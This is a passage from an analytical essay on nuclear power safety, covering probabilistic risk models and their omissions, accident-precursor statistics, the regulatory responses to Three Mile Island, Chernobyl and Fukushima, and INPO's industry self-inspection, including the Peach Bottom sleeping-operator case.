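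In this model, the average loss is finite only if βΛ is less than 1. If each step increases the loss tenfold, operators would have to stop more than nine in ten events at each stage to meet that condition. Defence in depth should go further and make each successive stage harder to reach, but the fitted exponent suggests that it has not. Other processes can produce the same distribution, however, so the model is only one possible explanation.

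Sornette and his co-authors also checked whether pooling old plants with new ones had distorted their result, by dividing the list into three periods at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. The rate of events fell by about 70 per cent after Chernobyl, but they found no significant change in the distribution of losses between the periods. They concluded that the industry had become better at preventing incidents but not at limiting the damage. However, a large change could go undetected in 99 events split three ways, and the 174 events that Sornette analysed with Wheatley and Sovacool do show one, around 1980.

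### What the models leave out

Nobody can prove that a risk assessment includes every path to core damage, and failures with a shared cause are especially hard to cover. Raju gives the example of Fukushima's 13 backup generators. If each had a one-in-ten chance of failing in a given year, independently of the others, 12 would fail in the same year about once in 100 billion years, but the tsunami disabled 12 at once.

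Serious risk assessments account for the possibility that one cause could disable several components together. The assessment for the Leibstadt plant includes 350 groups of components that could fail this way. But engineers usually allow for shared causes by estimating what fraction of failures have a shared cause, and past failures are of little use for judging the effects of a flood that has never reached the plant.

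A hazard from outside a plant can add more risk than everything else in the assessment combined. If faults inside the plant would melt its core once in 100,000 years, but a flood that cuts off all power and melts the core comes once in 1,000 years, the total rate is about once in 1,000 years, and better pumps will hardly change it. Engineers are also especially unsure of the size and frequency of extreme floods, as TEPCO's conflicting tsunami estimates showed.

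The NRC finished adding earthquakes to its plant models in 2017 and high winds in 2020. Most of the models still do not include fires or floods inside the plant, even though the highest-scoring precursor on the agency's list was a fire. Analysts have to judge those hazards separately.

Assessments also usually treat one reactor at a time and consider only unintentional failures. *Open Comprehensive Nuclear Events Database* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018) describes several events that fall outside these limits. In 2001, at Rovno in Ukraine, a crane being dismantled fell on cables leading to a reactor under construction, and the electrical fault caused two working reactors to scram. At Pickering in Canada in 1995, two technicians went to the wrong reactor and disabled one of its fast shutdown systems while it was running at full power.

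Wheatley and his co-authors report in both papers that 30 per cent of American precursors of "non-negligible" significance between 2000 and 2010 were missing from the risk models. One paper says the models were the NRC's, while the other refers to "their PSA", which could mean the plants' own. Both cite the NRC's *Status of the Accident Sequence Precursor Program* (2010), a paper from the agency's staff to its commissioners. The models were more likely the NRC's, because the agency scores precursors with its own.

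If so, some of the missing events may have involved hazards that the NRC knew it had not yet modelled, and the plants' own assessments may have covered some of them. One serious precursor can also outweigh dozens of small ones, so the missing 30 per cent of precursors did not necessarily carry 30 per cent of the risk. Even so, 30 per cent is a large share to miss after 25 years of work on such models. The agency's later experience is more reassuring, since it reports that from 2015 to 2024 it found no new ways for components to fail.

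### The ETH Zurich database

The group at ETH Zurich built its database because most records of nuclear events are closed to outsiders or hard to search. It covers about 900 events, more than 90 per cent of them from official sources. Of the civilian events, 787 happened at power plants. The group judged that 430 had some real bearing on core damage. About a quarter of these happened while the reactor was starting up, shutting down or already cold, when a plant might seem safest. Human error contributed significantly to more than 165.

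North America accounts for 55 per cent of these events but only 29 per cent of the world's reactor-years. The difference probably reflects better reporting more than worse plants, because the group found official information much harder to get in some other countries.

If the authorities had not already rated an event on the INES scale, the group did so. The scale is poor at measuring near misses, because an event that causes no harm cannot rise above level 3 even if it had a one-in-ten chance of becoming another Chernobyl.

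Wheatley and colleagues used the database to estimate core damage rates by region. The table separates the precursors from the accidents themselves.

| Region | Reactor-years | Core melts per 10,000 reactor-years, from precursors | Added by major accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, all years | 4,300 | 2.5 | 2.3 (Three Mile Island) |
| United States, from 1980 | 3,440 | 0.6 | None |
| North and Western Europe, Canada | 5,500 | 1.1 | None |
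| Japan, South Korea, India | 2,800 | 1.4 | 12.1 (Fukushima Daiichi, with the near miss at Fukushima Daini) |
| Eastern Europe and former Soviet Union | 2,300 | 4.8 | 4.3 (Chernobyl) |

Only the American figures come from modelling each event. The figures for other regions come from converting INES levels into probabilities, which is very imprecise. Japan's precursor rate looks ordinary without the 2011 events, so an analyst who added up its near misses in 2010 would have had little warning of Fukushima.

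Over the whole American record, the precursors add up to about 1.1 expected core melts, and one core has melted. The match is encouraging, but a single accident would also be consistent with totals several times higher or lower. Browns Ferry and Rancho Seco account for about 0.7 of the 1.1. Even without them, the significant precursors before 1980 give a rate of about 3 expected core melts per 10,000 reactor-years, five times the rate since then.

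Wheatley and colleagues conclude that the recent American record supports the plants' own assessments, which put the rate below one core melt per 10,000 reactor-years. The record supports them only in part, because it shows how often pumps fail and power lines go down, while the chance that core damage would have followed still comes from a PRA model. If the models leave out a path to core damage, that omission will usually make the precursor scores too low, as it does the plants' assessments.

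The group also used its results to estimate how much accidents add to the price of electricity. If one core melt occurs per 10,000 reactor-years and costs $100 billion on average, accidents cost $10 million per reactor each year, or about 0.1 cents per kilowatt-hour. But the group estimated that Chernobyl and Fukushima each cost between $213 billion and $415 billion, and losses are so heavy-tailed that the average depends on how bad the worst accident could be.

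## What regulators required after each accident, and what they declined

On 1 April 1979, four days after the accident at Three Mile Island, the NRC began sending bulletins with instructions to other plants. It had issued nine by 26 July, and the owners' replies satisfied its staff. A bulletin can change a procedure in weeks, but new equipment takes years. Commissioners may decide not to require it, engineers may find that it doesn't apply to their plant, owners may put off installing it, and inspectors may never check that it works.

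### The Three Mile Island Action Plan

Within months of the accident, the NRC told plant owners that a staff task force had recommended 20 licensing requirements and new rules on three matters. Operating plants were to complete the work in two stages over 16 months. The staff then drew up a much larger Action Plan. The NRC's *Clarification of TMI Action Plan Requirements* (1980), usually called NUREG-0737, set out the items the commissioners had approved and their schedules.

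Many items corrected something that had gone wrong that morning. Owners had to fit an indicator that showed whether the relief valve was really open, and instruments to warn the crew when the core was short of water. They also had to review the layout of their control rooms and put the most important readings on one display. New emergency procedures started from symptoms, such as falling pressure, so that operators could keep the core cool before they knew what was wrong.

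Standards for operators were low before the Three Mile Island accident. According to *Three Mile Island and the Federal Reform of the Nuclear Power Industry*, a historical article, an applicant for a licence needed a high-school education, two years' experience in power plants and a score of 70 per cent in the examination, and the NRC required no further training for those who barely passed. After the accident, the NRC raised the pass mark to 80 per cent, made more use of simulators and required an adviser with engineering training on every shift.

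Emergency planning changed even more. A 1980 rule required detailed plans for protecting people within about ten miles of each plant, with sirens and regular exercises, and plans for controlling food within about 50 miles. This gave local governments some power over the industry. On Long Island, New York, the county refused to take part in planning for the new Shoreham plant because it did not believe people could get away in time. The plant, which had cost more than $5 billion, closed without ever operating commercially.

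The NRC had begun stationing inspectors permanently at some plants before the accident, and afterwards it extended the programme to every plant. Resident inspectors see the plant every day, not only when its owner expects a visit. Congress also raised the maximum fine from $5,000 to $100,000 per violation in 1980, according to the same article.

The Kemeny Commission's most radical proposal was to replace the five-member commission that runs the NRC with a single administrator answerable to the president. President Carter instead kept the five commissioners and gave more power to their chairman and to the agency's executive director. Blandford and May see no clear consensus on which structure works better. A single head can act faster, but a president can also replace one person more easily than five.

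The NRC tracked what happened to the approved items. Some time after May 1990, it reported 19,608 possible items at 114 licensed reactors, or 172 for each. Engineers had found that 13,863 of these applied to the reactor concerned, and owners had carried out 13,665 of those, or 98.6 per cent. By September 1993, 61 items remained open across 109 operating plants, and 34 of those items were at Browns Ferry in Alabama, according to a letter to Congress from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1993).

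This is an impressive record for a programme that required so much of so many companies. But the count covers only items that the NRC had already approved, so it leaves out recommendations that failed earlier. The NRC's table of all the Action Plan items uses the label "DROP" for issues that the agency stopped pursuing. The programme was also slow. The task force had planned on 16 months for its first recommendations, and the last items of the full plan were still open 14 years after the accident.

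### The backfit rule

By the early 1980s, plant owners were complaining that the NRC's staff kept adding requirements without showing that they were worth the money. The NRC had had a rule since 1970 on backfits, which are new safety requirements imposed on plants that are already licensed. GAO, the auditing office of Congress, wanted senior officials to take control of the process, and recommended that no owner have to comply with a new requirement unless a designated official had imposed it on the basis of a documented analysis.

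The NRC adopted a stricter backfit rule in 1985. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, challenged it in court and won in 1987. The rule had failed to separate two kinds of requirement (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 1998). By law, the NRC may not consider cost when a measure is needed for "adequate protection" of the public, but it may do so when a measure would make an adequately safe plant safer. The NRC rewrote the rule in 1988 to make this distinction, and the courts upheld the new version.

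The Code of Federal Regulations' *Backfitting*, as in force in July 2026, requires the NRC to find, before it imposes a backfit, that the change would substantially increase overall protection and that the increase justifies the direct and indirect costs. The NRC can skip this analysis if the backfit is needed to make a plant comply with its licence or existing rules, to ensure adequate protection, or to redefine what counts as adequate.

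In its 1983 safety policy, the NRC valued avoided radiation exposure at $1,000 per person-rem. One person-rem is a dose of one rem (10 mSv) to one person, or a thousandth of that to each of a thousand people. As a simplified example of the cost test, suppose a filter would prevent 5 million person-rem of public exposure in a severe accident, such accidents happen once in 100,000 reactor-years, and the reactor will run for another 20 years. The filter would be expected to prevent 5,000,000 × 20/100,000, or 1,000 person-rem, so it is worth $1 million and would fail the test if it cost $5 million.

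But if severe accidents happen once in 10,000 reactor-years, the same filter is worth $10 million and passes easily. The accident record can't rule out either rate for a particular plant, so the decision depends on a risk model, and models tend to omit hazards that nobody has thought of. The NRC has since raised the value of a person-rem, and a real analysis also counts other harms, such as contaminated land. Whatever dollar figures are used, the result still depends on a very uncertain accident frequency.

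The test is also one-sided, because the staff must justify adding a requirement but nobody has to justify leaving one out. This is reasonable, since owners build plants expecting the rules to stay roughly the same, and an agency that can demand anything may impose many requirements of little value. It therefore matters most which measures the commissioners classify as necessary for adequate protection, because they can require those regardless of cost. The law does not define "adequate protection", and the commissioners can redefine it after an accident.

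### Too many rules or too few repairs

In *Nuclear Power Regulation* (1987), the sociologist Elizabeth Nichols and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky thought that the NRC's additions could themselves be dangerous. Their example was snubbers, devices that stop pipes from shaking in an earthquake. An NRC inspector told them that the number of snubbers had grown from four to 4,000 or 5,000. Snubbers can fail, get in inspectors' way, and hold pipes rigid when the metal expands and contracts. This stresses the pipes at every start-up and shutdown, while a strong earthquake may never come.

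Safety tests can also do harm. The owner of the St Lucie plant in Florida offered to start its emergency diesel generators and let them idle whenever the power grid was in trouble, to make sure they worked. The NRC's staff decided not to require this because running the engines without a load could damage them. Nichols and Wildavsky also count Chernobyl as an accident caused partly by a safety test. They are right, but it is weaker evidence of the harm from testing than they suggest, because the test was badly run and the reactor had design faults that no sensible testing policy would have made safe.

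Nichols and Wildavsky's best evidence is that the work that followed Three Mile Island took up many of the hours inspectors would have spent on routine inspections. NRC representatives admitted to a congressional committee that the agency had completed only about 30 per cent of the required inspections. Nichols and Wildavsky think the missed inspections may have contributed to a leak at Indian Point, New York, in 1982.

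They show that a safety measure can have harmful side effects, but they don't try to total the harms and benefits of all the new rules, and they say nobody knows how safe the plants had become. The backfit rule addresses part of their complaint by having the NRC consider, among other factors, the effects of making a plant more complex and the burden on the agency's staff.

The Project on Government Oversight, a campaign group, complained of the opposite problem. Its *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) reported that 76 high-priority safety improvements had still not been made, at a total of at least 62 plants, and that the NRC had yet to verify another 389 that the owners claimed to have finished. The NRC evidently thought that an owner's word was not enough, since it had set up a yearly public report that listed verification separately from installation. The unverified improvements may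 still have been sound.

The group was also angry about how the NRC used the word "resolved", which meant that the agency had either issued a requirement or decided, with reasons, that none was needed. Of 62 high-priority safety issues since 1984, it had resolved 33 without requiring anything. This doesn't prove that the industry controlled its regulator, though the group thought it did. Regulators study an issue to find out whether it matters, and an agency that turned every concern into a requirement would deserve the criticism that Nichols and Wildavsky made.

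A resolved problem that comes back is more worrying. After a large leak, the emergency pumps draw water from a sump at the bottom of the containment, and debris can clog the strainers that protect them, which could disable the emergency cooling. The NRC resolved this issue in 1985, but the Project on Government Oversight counted four recurrences in the next eleven years. The agency then reopened the question, and in 2004 it asked the owners of pressurised water reactors to reassess their sumps. Most of them fitted much larger strainers. The campaigners were right about this issue, which had been treated as settled.

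The two complaints can both be true. An agency that specifies thousands of details will struggle to check them all, and its staff may spend their days on small deviations while a serious question goes unresolved for years. An NRC engineer told Nichols and Wildavsky that problems seen in the field became a series of minor violations when translated into regulatory language, and that the record then no longer showed the danger of several faults occurring together.

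### The RBMK repairs and the American response to Chernobyl

The Soviet Union quickly modified its other RBMK reactors. Operators first had to keep more control rods in the core, a restriction much like the one the designers had announced after the Ignalina tests but never imposed. Over the next few years, engineers put about 80 fixed neutron absorbers into each core and raised the share of uranium-235 in the fuel from 2 to 2.4 per cent to compensate for the absorbers. These changes cut the extra power from boiling from about 4.5β, well above the one β that allows a runaway, to about 0.7β.

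The engineers also redesigned the control rods so that they no longer pushed water out of the bottom of the core, and cut the time for a full scram from 18 seconds to 12. A separate set of fast rods could shut the reactor down in about 2.5 seconds. These repairs dealt with the causes of the 1986 accident, but nobody gave the reactors a Western-style containment, which would have meant building a new shell around a very large existing plant. Lithuania closed Ignalina's two reactors in 2004 and 2009 as a condition of joining the European Union, and Russia still runs several RBMKs.

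In a 1989 report on Chernobyl, NUREG-1251, the US NRC found no need for immediate changes to its regulations, because American commercial reactors were so different from Chernobyl's and the existing rules already covered the main lessons. It recommended further study of some subjects, including accidents that begin at low power. The American reactor most like Chernobyl's was the N Reactor at Hanford, which used graphite and had no Western-style containment. It belonged to the Department of Energy, and the NRC did not regulate it. The department shut it down for safety improvements in January 1987 and never restarted it.

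The NRC's decision was reasonable on physical grounds. Blandford and May criticize the response to Chernobyl more broadly. They think the accident showed the value of safety features that work for some time without operator action, and they find that the industry has adopted such features only in limited cases. Designs that rely on them are harder to license and riskier to finance, so most manufacturers have kept offering improved versions of their existing designs.

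### American orders after Fukushima

An NRC task force reviewed the Fukushima accident in 90 days and made twelve recommendations in July 2011. The first, which the commissioners never adopted, was to replace the patchwork of rules for accidents beyond the design basis with a consistent framework. Others concerned earthquakes and floods, power failures, vents, spent fuel and emergency plans. Blandford and May predicted in 2012 that the backfit rule might play an important part in determining which recommendations the NRC adopted.

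In March 2012 the NRC issued three orders. One required every plant to keep its fuel cool after losing all its normal power, first with installed equipment, then with portable equipment kept on site, and finally with outside help. Another required reliable vents at 31 boiling water reactors with relatively small containments, including those of the Fukushima type. The third required better instruments for measuring the water level in used fuel pools.

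The commissioners treated the first two orders as necessary for adequate protection, so the cost test did not apply. American plants were no more dangerous in March 2012 than two years earlier, but the commissioners had changed their minds about how much protection was adequate. They did not treat the pool instruments as necessary for adequate protection, and exempted them from the backfit rule instead.

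The industry called its answer to the first order FLEX. Each plant bought portable pumps, generators, hoses and cables, and fitted connections for them. The companies also set up two shared depots, in Memphis and Phoenix, that can send more equipment to any American plant within about 24 hours. Plants don't have to predict the accident correctly for the equipment to help, since a portable pump is useful after a flood, a storm or a fire. But tired people have to move and connect it in whatever conditions the disaster has left, and at Fukushima workers faced debris, explosions and radiation.

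The argument over vents lasted longer. In an accident, operators may have to release steam and gas to stop the containment from bursting, and a filter on the vent would trap most of the radioactive particles. In 2012 the staff recommended filters, at about $15 million per reactor. They acknowledged that the calculated benefits were less than the cost, but asked the commissioners to give weight to defence in depth and the uncertainty of the calculation. In March 2013 the commissioners declined to order filters. They required vents that would still work after the core had melted, and told the staff to study filtering for a possible rule.

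The staff's further analysis found that the benefit to public health would be very small, partly because severe accidents were so unlikely and partly because pumping water into the containment would trap much of the radioactive material. Blandford and May had noted that water in the Fukushima containments did this impressively well. The commissioners ended work on a filtering rule in August 2015.

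They were not clearly wrong, given the evidence they had. The Fukushima accident had shown that water could trap much of the radioactive material a filter would, and $15 million might have improved safety more if spent elsewhere. But the calculation again relied on an estimated accident frequency, and an owner who thinks that estimate might be ten times too low has good reason to want a filter. A filter is also useful in accidents the models have missed, provided the gas leaves through the vent rather than a leak.

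In 2019 the commissioners turned the temporary orders into a permanent rule. After Fukushima, the NRC had made owners recalculate the floods and earthquakes their sites could face, and many of the results exceeded the plants' design basis. The staff's draft of the rule would have required owners to protect their FLEX equipment against these higher hazards. The commissioners removed this requirement by three votes to two. The majority preferred to address each site through reviews already under way, and held that a general requirement had not met the backfit rule. Jeff Baran and Stephen Burns dissented. Baran argued that plants would now have to prepare only for outdated estimates of the hazards, when better ones were available.

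The dissenters had the stronger case. FLEX exists for disasters worse than the design basis, and a flood that disables the plant's own generators could also reach portable ones in a shed built for the older, lower flood estimate. The majority could point out that many owners had already put their equipment out of reach of the higher floods. If so, the requirement would have cost those owners little and would mainly have affected the owners who had not.

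The NRC can require expensive flood protection when it chooses to. According to Blandford and May, it had told the owner of Fort Calhoun, a plant on the Missouri River in Nebraska, to protect the plant against water 1,014 feet above sea level. The owner contested this for a time. In June 2011 the river rose to nearly 1,007 feet, and the plant's existing berms and walls stood at 1,009. Blandford and May point out that floods have a "cliff edge", meaning that slightly more water can do far more damage once it comes over the wall.

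### Europe's stress tests

European regulators organised their response around the idea of a cliff edge. In 2011 and 2012, the EU countries, Switzerland and Ukraine put their plants through "stress tests". Each owner had to assume an earthquake or flood beyond the design basis, or a loss of all power or cooling, and work out how long it would take for the fuel to be damaged. The national regulator checked the answer, and then a team from other countries reviewed the regulator's work.

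Unlike the American cost test, this exercise can be done without knowing how likely the flood is. It would have suited TEPCO in 2008, when its engineers distrusted their own estimate of the tsunami. However, an owner can't use it to decide how much to spend, because every plant will fail if the imagined flood is high enough.

The European Commission concluded from the results in October 2012 that no plant needed to close but nearly all needed improvements. At 81 reactors, emergency equipment was not stored where it would survive widespread devastation, and 32 reactors had no filtered vents. The Commission estimated that the work would cost €10 billion to €25 billion for 132 reactors. It could not order the work, so each national regulator decided for itself. France went furthest. Its regulator required a "hardened core" of equipment able to survive extreme events, including an extra diesel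 generator for every reactor, and EDF formed a rapid-response force that can bring people and equipment to any of its plants.

A stress test depends on the plant owner's honesty and on how closely reviewers check the owner's work, and the international teams visited only some of the plants. The tests also left out most of the risk from terrorism, which governments discussed separately and in private. But publishing each country's results let outsiders see which regulators had accepted weaker protection than their neighbours.

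### Japan's new regulator

Japan took until September 2012 to replace the regulator that had overseen Fukushima. Blandford and May blamed the delay on disputes between the governing and opposition parties. The new Nuclear Regulation Authority has five commissioners and is attached to the environment ministry, whereas its predecessor belonged to the ministry that promotes nuclear power. In July 2013 the authority brought in new standards and applied them to existing plants. Nearly all reactors were already shut, and none could restart until it met them.

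In Japan, owners had to recalculate the largest earthquake and tsunami their plants might face, and protect the plants against them. They could not keep important buildings on top of a fault that might move. They also needed more backup power, filtered vents at boiling water reactors, and a separate emergency control centre in case of a terrorist attack. The law limited reactors to 40 years, with one possible extension of 20, but in 2023 parliament voted to let owners exclude from that limit the years their reactors had spent shut down for reasons such as the safety reviews.

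The authority has enforced these standards even when it was expensive. Sendai 1, in southern Japan, was the first reactor to restart, in August 2015, but it had to shut again in March 2020 because its owner had missed the deadline for the anti-terrorism centre. In November 2024 the authority issued its first outright refusal, rejecting Tsuruga 2, on the Sea of Japan, because it could not rule out an active fault under the reactor.

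Fourteen of the 54 reactors Japan had before the Fukushima accident had restarted by the end of 2024. In January 2026 TEPCO restarted Unit 6 at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, on the west coast, the company's first restart since the accident.

Evidence of a weakness in the new system emerged the same month. Chubu Electric, which owns the Hamaoka plant on the coast south-west of Tokyo, disclosed that its staff might have understated the earthquake risk there. The company had told the authority that it calculated a set of possible ground motions and used the one closest to the average. Staff seem instead to have picked a motion that suited them, then chosen the others so that it would be closest to the average. The authority suspended its review of the plant.

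Hamaoka stands in one of the most dangerous earthquake zones in Japan, and the authority's experts had examined these calculations for years without noticing the problem. The authority learned of it from a tip. The new regulator is independent of the industry, but it still relies on owners for data and usually sees only the calculations they choose to submit. The Japanese parliament's inquiry had found the same imbalance of knowledge in the old system. The authority did stop the review once it knew about the problem, which its predecessor might not have done.

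### Did the cheap lessons win?

Blandford and May observe that the industry prefers lessons that also make plants run better. The training and procedures that followed Three Mile Island fit that observation, and so does the American decision not to require filters, which are useful only if a core melts.

Several expensive measures don't fit this pattern. Emergency planning has no value in normal operation, yet the NRC required it within 18 months of Three Mile Island and continued to require it at Shoreham. After Chernobyl, the Soviet Union paid for new control rods and more enriched fuel. After the flood at Le Blayais, EDF improved the flood defences at most of the French plants considered at risk, for an estimated €110 million, or about €2 million for each of the country's 58 reactors. Japanese plant owners have spent far more on sea walls and stronger buildings.

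In each of these countries, the accident or near miss had just happened at home, which may matter more than whether a measure helps with everyday operation. Officials and owners found it easier to put off costly protection when the disaster had happened abroad, as the Americans did with filters and TEPCO did with flood defenses after Le Blayais.

Filtered vents are another exception to this pattern. Sweden had fitted them to all its reactors by the end of 1988, and France and Germany followed, although none of the three had had a major accident. Swedish politicians had decided that an accident must not contaminate large areas of land, and they did not require proof that the filters would pay for themselves. When the American commissioners looked at similar equipment, they asked about expected doses to the public. Countries therefore adopted different measures partly because their regulators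 had to answer different questions.

These are about a dozen well-known cases, and lessons that improve operation also tend to be cheap, so it is hard to tell whether they were adopted for their usefulness or their low cost. The Action Plan's 172 items would allow a better test. Someone could sort them by cost and by usefulness in normal operation, then compare how long owners took to complete each one. Owners eventually completed nearly all the approved items that applied to them, so any preference for the convenient ones should appear in the delays and in the items that the NRC dropped before asking anyone to install them.

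## How INPO polices American nuclear plants

In March 1980, a year after Three Mile Island, a group of power company executives met with the NRC's commissioners to describe the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which they had founded to inspect their own plants and improve the way people ran them. They told the commissioners that their industry had confused safety with obeying regulations. NRC's *Progress, Status & Plans of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1980) is the transcript of that meeting.

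Every American power company with a nuclear plant belongs to INPO and helps pay for it, although no law requires this. INPO's inspectors can't fine anyone or order a reactor to shut down, so their influence depends on how much the companies are willing to pressure one another.

### Why the companies agreed to inspections

Most American power companies in 1979 had a monopoly in their own territory, so they competed less directly than car makers do, but they were not used to having people from other companies judge their managers. They became willing to accept this after Three Mile Island because the accident hurt all of them. The NRC had other owners of Babcock & Wilcox reactors, including Duke Power, shut them down for changes. Duke's president, William Lee, became INPO's first chairman. In the slides *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)*, former utility executive Wallace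 (2011) counted 100 new plants cancelled after the accident. Companies had begun cancelling orders years earlier, as demand slowed and costs rose, but the accident made new plants even harder to justify.

The companies also had a financial tie to one another. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, a plant's owner buys private insurance against claims from the public. Congress amended the act in 1975 so that if an accident does more damage than that insurance covers, every owner of a large reactor pays part of the excess, up to a fixed sum per reactor.

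Jack Devanney, who argues on his blog for cheaper nuclear power, calls the act a "suicide pact" and thinks Three Mile Island made the owners see that they were insuring each other. That probably overstates their risk in 1979, when an owner could owe at most $5 million per reactor. The claims from the accident, about $71 million, fell within the plant's ordinary insurance, so no other company had to contribute. The maximum has since risen to about $158 million per reactor, so a company with 20 reactors could now owe more than $3 billion for an accident at another company's plant.

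The accident also exposed a cost that Price-Anderson does not cover: buying electricity elsewhere while a reactor is out of action. The owners formed a mutual insurer, now called Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), to cover it. Under the terms described in 1980, payments would begin six months after an accident, at $2 million a week for a year and $1 million a week for another year, or $156 million in all. Members would owe an extra premium if one of them had an accident, and one of the men at the NRC meeting said this made him want to be sure his colleagues were as good as he was.

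### The founding date and the Navy

The nuclear companies decided to create INPO in the spring of 1979, soon after the accident, although some accounts say that they acted on the advice of the Kemeny Commission, which reported at the end of October. Lee told the NRC that the companies had seen the need in April and May. Nuclear News' *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO* (2026) notes that the commission's recommendations mentioned INPO as a suitable body to set standards and evaluate plants, so the plan must already have existed when the commission strengthened the case for it. INPO was formally established in December 1979, according to *our history*, a page by its international counterpart, WANO.

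INPO considered 107 candidates for its first president and chose Eugene "Dennis" Wilkinson, a retired vice admiral. He had been the first captain of the USS Nautilus, the world's first nuclear-powered submarine, and had helped set up the teams that inspected the Navy's reactors. That experience led him to expect an inspection team to be much better by its nineteenth visit, so he wanted most inspectors to be permanent. Each team would also include one or two people borrowed from power companies, who would go home having seen good and bad practices at other plants.

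His successor, Zack Pate, had commanded nuclear submarines and worked for Admiral Hyman Rickover, who founded the Navy's nuclear programme, according to the Naval Submarine League. Two later long-serving presidents of INPO, James Ellis and Robert Willard, had been admirals. They brought the Navy's habit of frequent, blunt inspection. An admiral can dismiss a captain who ignores an inspector, but INPO's president has no such power over the companies that pay his salary and can only try to persuade them.

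### Inspections, ratings and pressure

In its early years, INPO would send six to eight people to a plant for one or two weeks. They watched operators and maintenance crews, examined equipment, and checked training, radiation protection, emergency plans and the company's support for the plant. They judged all this against what Wilkinson called "benchmarks of excellence", meaning the best practice found at any plant. If one company finds a better way to control maintenance, the benchmark rises for everyone, even if the NRC's rules stay the same.

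Peter Bradford, an NRC commissioner, saw a difficulty with this. Pollution limits are numbers, so anyone can tell which of two limits is stricter. But INPO and the NRC might ask for different operating practices without either standard being clearly higher. Lee hoped the NRC would eventually accept INPO's approval in place of its own checks, as it already accepted the engineering code for pressure vessels.

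By 2010 INPO was reviewing every American reactor about every two years, and some 13,000 experts had taken part, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. The inspectors write up each weakness as a finding with a recommendation and note whether an earlier team also reported it. They present the results in person to the company's chief executive at an exit meeting.

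INPO also gives the plant an overall rating from 1, the best, to 5. It does not publish the ratings, but the chief executives of other companies learn them. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Rees's study of INPO's first years, describes a private session at the annual conference in which INPO's president showed the chief executives how each company's plants had done. An executive whose plant got a 5 sat among people who might one day have to pay for an accident there and who knew the business well enough not to accept his excuses.

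A plant's rating also affects its insurance premium and coverage, according to Wallace. The companies first considered refusing replacement-power insurance to anyone outside INPO, but their lawyers worried about antitrust law, which restricts agreements among companies to shut others out. In 1980 the connection between INPO and insurance was still loose. By November 1984 NEIL was requiring at least one company, Philadelphia Electric, to have INPO send NEIL every evaluation report as a condition of cover.

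If a plant does badly, INPO returns sooner and makes extra visits to check on progress. If the chief executive doesn't respond, INPO's president can take the matter to the company's board. Ellis testified that in its first 15 years INPO had persuaded some companies to shut plants down, or to delay starting them, until they had dealt with particular safety problems. Wallace recalls that some members challenged INPO's authority in its first five years, but that a review by senior executives gave it more power.

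### Training and event reports

INPO inspects its members' plants and also accredits their training programmes. Its staff first analyse the tasks in a job, such as starting a pump or responding to a falling water level, and then work out what someone must know to do them. Each plant designs its own courses within that framework, and an accrediting board that includes people from outside the industry decides whether they are good enough. The NRC relies on this system for operator and maintenance training instead of running its own, which is the nearest thing to the arrangement Lee had hoped for.

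INPO also began comparing what went wrong at different plants, which had been nobody's job before Three Mile Island. In 1980 it agreed to work with the Nuclear Safety Analysis Center, a research group the power companies had set up after the accident, to study every event report that plants sent to the NRC. They could set a report aside as unimportant only if both agreed. They sent any lessons to the other plants, and each company had to reply that it had made a change or explain why it didn't need to. INPO's inspectors would check the reply at the next evaluation.

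INPO responded quickly to an early incident at Crystal River, a Babcock & Wilcox plant in Florida. An electrical fault upset the plant's controls on 26 February 1980, and INPO had people there the next day. Two weeks later, Wilkinson told the NRC that the plant's owner and other users of the same type of reactor already had a draft report. By contrast, Michelson had waited nine months for a reply to his warning about misleading gauges.

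### Peach Bottom

Philadelphia Electric, which owned the Peach Bottom plant and its two working reactors on the Susquehanna River in Pennsylvania, tested what INPO could do with a company that would not listen. INPO's dealings with the company were private, but Pate described them in a long letter to its directors. The letter became public because the company's president, Austin, forwarded it to the NRC (Austin, 1988).

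In December 1984 INPO's inspectors found that performance at the plant was declining. They told the chief executive, James Everett, that supervisors were unwilling to confront poor work, and that plant managers expected head office to overrule them if they tried. A year later INPO gave the plant its lowest rating. On 3 January 1986 Pate wrote to Everett that standards were "unacceptably low". Pate warned that the pattern would not change until Everett dealt with it personally, according to a chronology by Three Mile Island Alert.

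Pate went to Philadelphia that April after operators mishandled the control rods. Similar errors had already happened at other plants, but nobody at Peach Bottom had trained the operators on them. The reports INPO circulated about such errors could not help a plant that didn't use them. In June 1986 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission fined the company $200,000 for a series of operators' errors, which it blamed on a "generally complacent attitude". INPO inspected again in October, saw some improvement and raised the rating to 4.

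Philadelphia Electric had meanwhile hired six engineers from General Electric to join the shifts and help make the operators more professional. The engineers saw operators sleeping and told the company's managers, without result. They then told the NRC, on 24 March 1987 according to the agency's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987). A week later the NRC ordered the company to shut down Unit 3 within 36 hours. Unit 2 was already shut for refuelling. Witnesses later told the company's investigators about video games, rubber-band fights and one occasion when everybody in the control room was asleep.

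INPO correctly identified weak supervision more than two years before the shutdown, but it did not discover the sleeping or make the company change. The NRC had done little better before the engineers came forward. Both may have missed the sleeping because people tend to stay awake when inspectors are in the room. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers* calls the sleeping a deliberate practice that management knew about and tolerated. If so, an inspector who relied on management to report problems would not have heard about it.

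The company at first treated the affair as a problem with the operators at one plant. In August 1987 Pate told a committee of its directors that the approach at head office had not changed and that improvements were unlikely to last. The NRC's commissioners also rejected the company's explanation. In September INPO again gave Peach Bottom the lowest rating, and in December Pate had to argue with Austin before the company would let INPO see the witnesses' statements.

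In his letter of 11 January 1988, Pate called the operators' conduct "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". He pointed out that operators and plant managers had lost their jobs, while nobody at head office seemed to have been held accountable. He asked the company to send the letter to NEIL, the plant's other owners and the heads of the NRC. Everett and Austin left the company that year. The NRC fined the company $1.25 million, then a record, and let the plant restart in April 1989.

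It is hard to say how much of this INPO achieved. The two executives had stayed nine months after the NRC's shutdown order, and Pate aimed his letter at them, so it probably helped to remove them. But Pate was writing to a company that had two idle reactors and needed the NRC's permission to restart them. When he made much the same complaints in 1986, the plant was running and earning money, and Everett could ignore him.

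Part of Pate's advice is also questionable, because without the General Electric engineers the NRC might not have learned about the sleeping. Pate warned the company against adding so many outside reviewers that its own managers felt less responsible, and he thought, perhaps correctly, that the operators' resentment of the engineers had made their behaviour worse.

### Why the pressure works, when it does

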